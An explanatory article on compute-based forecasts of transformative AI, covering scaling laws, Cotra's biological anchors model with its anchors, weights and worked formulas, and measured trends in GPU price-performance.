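# Compute-cost and algorithmic-progress assumptions in forecasts of transformative AI

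## What compute-based forecasts of AI try to do

A compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence starts with an estimate of how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a system with a stated ability, and uses it to work out the year in which somebody could pay for that many operations. That year depends on how fast computation gets cheaper, how fast developers' budgets grow and how fast better methods reduce the computation needed. These rates compound, so a modest disagreement about any of them can shift the date by a decade or more.

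The best-known forecasts of this kind came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and reported in the announcement that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had funded work on AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

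These forecasts try to estimate when "transformative AI" will arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years. His definition concerns effects on the world, so a system need not resemble a human mind to qualify, and being clever is not enough. A later note, Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, mainly stresses that Open Philanthropy had in mind a much larger change than people usually mean by a "transformative technology". It also repeats Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of such AI by 2036.

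A grant-maker would want a more precise forecast partly because the value of a grant depends on when transformative AI arrives. Training a generation of safety researchers is a sensible use of money if it is thirty years away, but a poor one if it is five. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a later series of posts for lay readers, Karnofsky argued that the sooner such AI might arrive, the more important it is to think now about how to make the change go well.

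### Counting computation

These forecasts measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a machine performs each second. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model. For language models there is a handy approximation, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived by counting operations. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training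 program must then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. By early 2026, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). That is about 300 times as much as GPT-3, or two and a half orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

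### Scaling laws

Counting operations would be of little use to a forecaster if nobody knew what extra operations buy. Kaplan and colleagues gave the first systematic answer for language models. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. When neither of the other two quantities was holding the model back, the loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute:

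L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on details such as the vocabulary, and the law for compute assumes a sensible split between model size and data. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. Halving the loss through compute alone would take 2²⁰ (roughly a million) times as much compute. The returns are small but regular. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude, so forecasters can extrapolate by extending the line.

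Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the recipe. Kaplan's team had advised developers to put most of any new compute into bigger models: for a tenfold budget, 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, so about 3.2 times each. They tested this with a model named Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute budget on far less text, across a wide range of tasks. Their fitted formula also has a floor:

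L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little training data.

These fits are less general than the word "law" implies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that the pattern may break down at untested scales, and forecasts of transformative AI have to apply it at those scales.

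### Why computation became the stand-in for progress

Scaling laws were one of several reasons for focusing on compute. The research group Epoch AI gave the others in a guide to Open Philanthropy's 2020 model. Compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power. Compute had also grown far more than other drivers of AI progress. By the guide's 2022 figures, it had increased by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, compared with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. The efficiency figure covers only image recognition, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to allow for a large error.

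Later data support the choice, mainly for frontier models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined what accounted for the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80–90% of performance among the best models of each period. Across all 809, it explained only 32% of the variation, and much of the rest was attributable to the developer or the individual model. Compute is therefore a poor gauge of a randomly chosen model's performance but a decent one at the frontier, which is what matters for dating the first transformative system.

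A harder problem is that scaling laws predict a model's loss, while forecasters need to know what the model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews work finding that performance on practical tests is only weakly related to the loss at the end of initial training. Commercial value is even harder to infer from loss. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. And no scaling law gives the loss at which AI would transform an economy, so forecasters have to get that threshold from another source.

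### Prices, budgets and algorithms

Suppose that the finishing line is known. The date then turns on the three rates, each of which has its own vocabulary.

Price-performance is the number of FLOP that one dollar buys. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled roughly every two years for about half a century, though people often use the name for improvements in price-performance. Transistor counts don't reflect what a chip costs or how well its design suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Price-performance can therefore improve through better design even if transistor counts don't change, and rising chip prices can cancel out the gains from adding transistors. Training compute differs from both measures because it also reflects how much developers spend. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that it has doubled about every 6.6 months since 2012,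 close to four times as fast as transistor counts did.

Willingness to spend is the most that anyone would pay for the computation in one training run. Multiplying it by price-performance gives the largest run affordable in a given year.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, Chinchilla's better split between parameters and data meant that a developer could have matched Gopher with less compute. To put such gains on the same scale as hardware, forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If the methods of 2026 needed a tenth of the compute that the methods of 2020 did, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would count as 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. This is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that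 the size of an algorithmic gain can depend heavily on the scale of the model and on the older method chosen for comparison.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold each year. It multiplies the annual growth in compute per dollar (about 1.5 times, over six decades), hardware investment (2.5 times, over the last decade) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times). The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10.

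### Halving times and yearly factors

Some forecasters quote a halving time, the years it takes for a cost or a requirement to fall by half. Others quote a yearly factor, or OOM per year. Converting between them takes one line of algebra. If a price halves every h years, then the amount that a dollar buys grows each year by the factor

g = 2^(1/h).

An annual improvement factor of g corresponds to a halving time of h = log 2 / log g years, and to log₁₀ g, or 0.301/h, orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Open Philanthropy's 2020 model has the price of computation halving every 2.5 years, so the computation a dollar buys grows 1.32 times each year, or 0.12 OOM. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, the computation required halves every 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months.

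| Trend | Yearly factor | Halving or doubling time (years) | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation, 2020 model | 1.32 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Moore's law (transistor counts) | 1.41 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Compute per dollar, Genewein and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| Hardware investment, Genewein and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Genewein and colleagues | 3 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
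| Last three combined | 11.25 | 0.29 | 1.05 |

OOM are convenient for rough estimates because they add, whereas yearly growth factors multiply. In an invented example, transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of the largest run so far, a gap of 6 OOM. At 1.05 OOM a year, the gap closes in 5.7 years. Without algorithmic progress, it takes about 10.5 years. If budgets also stop growing, it takes 34 years if falling prices multiply the compute a dollar buys by 1.5 a year and 50 years if they multiply it by 1.32, a 16-year difference between two rates that look almost alike in the table.

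### From brain comparisons to training costs

Forecasters were extrapolating computing power long before anyone had fitted a scaling law, using estimates of the human brain's computing power as the threshold for human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. These dates come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the method's record as surprisingly good compared with what contemporaries would probably have said. That is generous to Moravec's first forecast. He put the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ FLOP/s, and according to the blogger Scott Alexander, computers reached the power he had projected for 2010 two years early, but human-level AI did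 not arrive.

One explanation is that Moravec priced a computer as fast as a brain but left out the computation needed for training. Such a computer may be able to run a brain-sized model, but the model has to be trained first, and training takes far more computation than running. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token, and training it took as much computation as processing 900 billion tokens.

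Open Philanthropy's researchers took up this method. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate the brain's speed in FLOP/s. That same year, his colleague Ajeya Cotra built on his work in her biological anchors model, which estimates when training a transformative model will become affordable. She released it as a draft and cautioned in her covering post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that many of the inputs were still in flux and that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Tom Davidson's January 2023 report kept Cotra's method of estimating the compute required and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that makes later AI cheaper to train.

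## How the biological anchors model turns rates into dates

Cotra used "transformative model" to mean a single system that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were at work. She made "transformative" measurable by tying it to economic growth. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she said that the economy was doubling about every 25 years and that a transformative model would cut this to two and a half years.

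Her calculation combines a requirements distribution, which estimates how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, with a forecast of how many FLOP a developer could buy in each later year. The requirements distribution takes up most of the report and accounts for most of the uncertainty, since it spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

The "requirement" is the amount of computation that would have let researchers train a transformative model after two to five years of trying, if it had suddenly become available in 2020. The forecast depends on the assumption that such an amount exists. Cotra told Filan that a reader who gives that assumption a 10% chance can't get more than a 10% probability of transformative AI this century from the biological anchors model, whatever happens to prices and budgets.

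### A model the size of a brain

Three of the six anchors start from an estimate of how fast the human brain computes. Carlsmith's central estimate was about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second and performs the equivalent of perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP each time. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so computation inside a neuron adds little to the total unless it takes more than a thousand times as many FLOP as a synapse does. Carlsmith considered the usual objection, that the brain must do a lot of computation nobody has noticed, and found most of the proposed sources implausible, though the estimate remains uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude.

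Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, then multiplied the brain's speed by ten. She subtracted about one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and added about two because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. For instance, the AI researcher Paul Christiano found that human technologies are typically one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy use. The result is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person could in one second (three or four words, for a language model).

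Someone using the same brain-based argument in 1960, when algorithms were far worse, could have reached much the same estimate. Cotra replied that the comparison with nature would have looked less favourable in 1960, and that she had made the distribution wide enough for ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction to make little difference. That is a reasonable response, but the central value still depends on a judgement about how good the methods of 2020 were.

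Cotra next converted the transformative model's computing speed into a number of parameters. In most neural networks, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 operations per run, and she expected a transformative model to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. A model at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

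### Data, and how long a task lasts

Training cost follows from size, through a scaling law for data:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. Cotra relied mainly on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and on learning theory, which suggests that data needs grow roughly in proportion to parameters. Her central values, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, give about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points for 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Chinchilla, which came two years later, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio the same model would need 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times as many, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in H.

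H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word. It may be ten minutes for a game of StarCraft and an hour for a hard textbook problem. In evolution, the test is whether an animal reproduces, which takes months or years. Since each data point lasts H seconds, a horizon ten times longer requires ten times as much training compute.

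Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and split it into three ranges of equal width on a logarithmic scale. Each became an anchor of its own:

- short: 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a midpoint of 32 seconds
- medium: 1,000 to 1 million seconds, with a midpoint of 8.8 hours
- long: 1 million to 1 billion seconds, with a midpoint of about a year

Multiplying the central values gives 2 × 10³², 2 × 10³⁵ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP for the short, medium and long horizons. Cotra instead drew the inputs from wide distributions and reported lower medians, at 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's guide gives central values of 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one, so all these estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

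Cotra's case for long horizons starts with how much more experience machines need than people to learn a skill. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a human professional needs a few years. GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and was still less useful than a person for nearly all language work. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that nobody was likely to write such a learning method by hand. The method would have to emerge from training, through meta-learning, or learning to learn. In animals, it emerged through natural selection over generations that lasted months or years, so a horizon of that length is a natural first guess.

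She tested this explanation on a smaller problem. Suppose that a model has to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. Its horizon is about an hour (3,600 seconds), and it might need 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which is larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's. The formula then gives

3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or about $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had spent that much on such a thing, so the lack of good meta-learning in 2020 fitted the theory. It is weak evidence, however, because the lack of good meta-learning would also fit the view that the methods themselves were wrong.

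The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. People can reward behaviour they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can separately practise the short steps from which long reasoning can be built. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota, for example, played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. Finally, much valuable work consists of short tasks. Cotra thought that models trained on such tasks could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of human labour by value, and her examples included customer service and routine programming.

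A real training run would mix tasks of different lengths, and the average length depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a share q of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. This parameter, which nobody had measured, therefore changes the training compute by about five orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that scaling-law researchers could help forecasts like hers most by studying horizon length directly.

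### Lifetimes, genomes and evolution

The other three anchors draw on biology in different ways.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, and existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She therefore raised the median by three orders of magnitude, which she described as somewhat arbitrary.

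The genome anchor keeps the brain-like running speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, rather than among the brains themselves. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, when 1 to 100 is normal. She kept the anchor mainly because the genome might indicate how much of a model's learning has to happen over long horizons.

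The evolution anchor covers all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP/s), over about 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought engineers could probably use much less computation, for example with smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability than in nature, but she did not lower the figure, partly to make up for computation she might have missed.

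### Weighting the anchors

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability at the low end of each one. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, a company could have trained a transformative model for about $1 million, and somebody would surely have done it already. She set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it by steadily smaller amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have cost about $30 billion or less in 2020. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and about 30% of the lifetime anchor's, which raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

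This adjustment is one of the more contested steps. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that it ruled out their view in advance, and Cotra conceded to Filan that it partly did. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) also calls the adjustment too radical. The argument from markets is strong at a million dollars but much weaker at ten billion, because a company would have to believe in the result before risking that much. Cotra's sliding scale reflects this, though its end points are guesses.

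In setting the weights, she treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default because it extends existing methods and assumes no shortcuts. She gave an 80% chance that the computation this network requires, or less, would be enough, and a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount or less would be. Her main reason for the 90% was that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have had the abilities of a primitive jellyfish.

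The table gives her median and weight for each anchor, how fast she expected better algorithms to lower the requirement, and the most they could ever lower it.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Halving time of requirement (years) | Largest fall (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 | 2 |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 | 3 |
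| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 | 4 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

Hobbhahn's summary of the 2020 inputs gives the same weights. Epoch AI's guide gives 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, which doesn't match Cotra's text. Her template spreadsheet gives equal weight to all six anchors and no weight to "none of these", but it is meant for readers to fill in with their own numbers. When she tried equal weights as a check, the median barely moved, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years changed a good deal.

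Cotra acknowledged that her weights on the anchors are opinions. Most of the criticism she had received by 2021 concerned these weights, with some readers insisting that the compute implied by the lifetime anchor would be enough and others that it would take as much as evolution did. In his best guess, Hobbhahn cuts the weight on the genome anchor to 1% and on the evolution anchor to 3%, because he thinks genome bytes don't translate plausibly into parameters and modern training methods are far more efficient than natural selection.

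### What a developer could afford

For the second half of the model, Cotra took 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar as an optimistic figure for 2020. She assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. Improvement then slows towards a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, a little over six orders of magnitude above the 2025 figure. She set the ceiling by guessing that the next 80 years would bring about half as many orders of magnitude of improvement as the previous 75, which brought twelve.

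Willingness to spend starts at about $1 million, the cost of AlphaStar, and rises steeply to $1 billion in 2025. It then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. In the 2021 interview, Cotra used a doubling time of two and a half years, and spending reached the limit in about 2050. These sums assume that developers believe they have a good chance of getting something extraordinary for the money.

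In the model, algorithmic progress lowers the amount of compute required. Cotra assumed slower progress and less room for improvement where an anchor's requirement was already low, because such anchors presuppose methods closer to the best possible. She based the rates on two studies of past progress, but said she had "basically nothing to go on" in estimating how much total improvement was possible.

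The model uses a single number per year for each of the three trends. Only the requirement has a probability distribution, so every probability the model produces reflects uncertainty about the requirement alone.

### From two curves to a probability

In each year t, the model compares affordable computation A(t) with the requirement under each anchor, Rᵢ(t). If wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, then

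P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ(t) ≤ A(t)).

Suppose, for illustration, that by some year A(t) exceeds 90% of the lifetime distribution, 70% of the short-horizon one, 50% of the genome and medium-horizon ones, 20% of the long-horizon one and 10% of the evolution one. Weighting these shares and adding them gives 0.045 + 0.14 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.01, or about 43%. A year later A(t) is higher and each Rᵢ(t) is lower, so the total rises.

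The model also lowers the 10% weight on "none of these" to 3% by 2100 and divides the difference among the six anchors in proportion to their weights. This adjustment is a crude allowance for breakthroughs that make an impossible problem possible. When Cotra turned it off during the interview, the probability for 2100 fell from nearly 80% to about 70%.

With Cotra's own inputs, the probability that a transformative model is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. It passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the same dates for 10% and 50%, and in Hobbhahn's table the probability reaches 75% in about 2085. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, and in 2022 she revised it to an earlier date.

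The model's probability of transformative AI rises from 10% to 50% in about 20 years, then takes more than 30 years to rise another 25 percentage points. The rise slows because, by the middle of the century, spending can grow no faster than the economy and algorithmic progress is nearing its limit, so most further growth in effective compute has to come from falling hardware prices.

### Affordable is not the same as deployed

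These are the dates when somebody could afford the training run. Hobbhahn stresses that they are not forecasts of when anyone will have trained the model, let alone when it will have changed the economy, and guesses that this could take up to four more years.

The length of a training run also depends on more than money. Filan pointed out that a computer performing 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need about 100,000 days, or more than 300 years, to perform 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra replied that developers can spread much of the work across many machines. A model that needs 100 million examples may learn well from a thousand successive steps of 100,000 examples each. She thought this would probably work for the anchors that require less compute, but was unsure about evolution and the longest horizons, where each example takes so long.

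Developers may also lack the right data or training environments when they can already afford the computation. But several specialised systems might together transform the economy before any single model could. Cotra judged that such considerations roughly cancel out around the median. She thought the model was too optimistic about early dates, because there would be little time to get round unforeseen obstacles. She thought it was too pessimistic about late dates, because researchers will probably have found other routes by then.

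### The calculation in one line

A single requirement and constant rates reduce the whole model to a division. Let A₀ be the computation that a developer can afford in the starting year, and R₀ the requirement in the same year. Let p be the halving time of prices, s the doubling time of spending and a the halving time of the requirement, all in years. After T years,

affordable computation = A₀ × 2^(T/p) × 2^(T/s)

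requirement = R₀ × 2^(−T/a)

Setting the two equal and taking logarithms to base 10 gives

T = D / g

where D = log₁₀(R₀/A₀) is the gap in orders of magnitude and

g = 0.301 × (1/p + 1/s + 1/a)

is the number of orders of magnitude by which the gap closes each year. The 0.301 is log₁₀ 2, which converts doublings into factors of ten.

Take 2025 as the starting year. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Let the requirement be 10³³, which lies between the short- and medium-horizon medians, and let p = 2.5, s = 2 and a = 2.5. Then

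D = 33 − 26.6 = 6.4

g = 0.301 × (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.39

T = 6.4 / 0.39 ≈ 16.4 years,

and the run becomes affordable in about 2041. Of the 6.4 orders of magnitude, spending supplies about 2.5, and cheaper computation and better algorithms supply about 2 each.

This example starts in 2025 because Cotra assumed spending would double every few months before then and every two years afterwards, and a formula with one constant rate can't cover both periods. The formula also turns one requirement into one date, while her model uses a distribution of requirements and so gives a probability for every year.

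The more serious omission is the ceilings on algorithmic progress and spending. The example uses two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, and Cotra capped this at two for the short-horizon anchor and three for the medium-horizon one. In her model progress slows as it nears its ceiling, so even this example would give a date somewhat later than 2041. Spending stays just under its ceiling of 1% of GDP. With a US economy of about $21 trillion in 2020, a budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches that ceiling in about 2042.

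The error grows quickly for larger requirements. The long-horizon median of 10³⁸ leaves a gap of 11.4 orders of magnitude. With that anchor's halving time of two years, the formula gives 27 years to close the gap, or a date of 2052. If spending stops growing at 1% of GDP and algorithms stop improving after four orders of magnitude, the requirement is not met until about 2063.

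## How fast computation gets cheaper

In the biological anchors model, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Measured halving times range from about a year and a half to more than four years, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers chose to measure. Most recent studies cover GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first made for video games. They suit neural networks because they perform thousands of multiplications at once.

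### From a price tag to FLOP per dollar

Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed and sometimes its price. To work out what a dollar buys, a forecaster also needs to know how long the chip will stay in service and what share of its peak speed a real training run achieves:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × share achieved × seconds in service / price.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). It cost about $30,000 that year. If the chip runs for two years, as Cotra assumed, and training achieves a third of the peak, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Changing just one of these assumptions can change the estimate greatly.

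| Change to the calculation | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training achieves half of peak speed | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| The chip lasts six years | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| The chip works in an older 32-bit format | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| The developer rents it at $2.74 an hour | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

These changes are all plausible. Training runs achieve 20% to 70% of peak speed, and many cloud companies write their chips off over six years. Rent covers electricity, the building and the owner's profit, while the price of a chip excludes all of these, as well as the server and cabling around it. Epoch AI used release prices where it could find them, and otherwise used cloud rents, assuming that 40% of the rent was profit. Published prices are a rough guide because large buyers negotiate private discounts.

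Researchers estimate the halving time of the price of computation by plotting the logarithm of FLOP/s per dollar against chips' release dates, fitting a straight line and using its slope. A mistake that stays the same from year to year does not affect the result, because it moves the line without changing the slope. For example, assuming that every chip achieves a third of its peak instead of half only lowers the line. The slope changes only if something else changes over the same years, such as the number format or the kind of chip that people buy.

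### What the measurements found

The longest records show the steepest falls in the price of computation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2001 that the number of instructions per second a dollar buys had doubled every 1.6 years, and a 2014 series by Muehlhauser and Rieber has the same doubling time. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such records, reports that the 2014 series begins in 1940 and covers 14.2 orders of magnitude of improvement in 74 years. Both series draw largely on data that Moravec gathered, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The doubling time also depends on the unit. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found a doubling time of 1.7 years for instructions and 2.3 years for floating-point operations.

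GPUs at first seemed to be improving more slowly. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* tracked the lowest price of 32-bit computation on sale at each date, which fell by about 17% a year, halving every 3.7 years. This record changes only when a lower price appears, so it rests on few data points and has long flat stretches.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, used two databases to compile a sample of 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across the whole sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. It doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years among the 57 that offered the best value in the month of their release. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the figure for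 the whole sample, partly because laboratories with growing budgets had been moving to better chips, which would make the machine-learning figure overstate hardware progress. They considered a doubling time below 2 years or above 3 years implausible.

Those figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers were already moving away from. A format with fewer bits stores each number less precisely, but it needs smaller circuits and moves less data. Neural networks tolerate the lost precision well. In 2017 Nvidia also began building tensor cores into its chips. These units multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and each first-generation core could perform 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle.

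In 2023, Epoch AI measured the speedup from lower-precision formats on 47 chips common in machine learning. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or nearly seven years of progress at the 2.3-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for 32-bit speed. The best chip to buy also depends on the format. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX was the best value for 32-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times its value in a 4-bit format.

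This persuaded Hobbhahn that he had been wrong. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he had replaced Cotra's 2.5-year halving time with 2.8 years, the only one of his changes that lengthened timelines. He withdrew the change in December 2023, explaining that it relied on 32-bit figures and that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law with tensor cores and narrower number formats.

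He was right about the past, but narrower formats can't supply gains for long. Going from 16 bits to a single bit allows four halvings. If each one doubled a chip's speed, the total gain would be 1.2 OOM, or about ten years of progress at Cotra's rate. Training also often needs more precision than running a finished model does. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible that such gains could continue. For this reason, they object to "Huang's law" (named after Nvidia's chief executive), the claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. Measurements behind it compare older chips in 16-bit formats with newer ones in 4-bit formats, and show nearly double the progress that Del Sozzo's team found.

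Their own dataset covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in 16-bit formats (doubling about every 2.0 years) and 31.3% in 32-bit formats (about every 2.5 years). The 16-bit trend still includes a one-off jump, because chips before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits and the team used their 32-bit speeds instead. Raw speed grew faster, by 62.3% a year in 16-bit formats, but release prices rose by 14.8% a year, which offset part of the gain.

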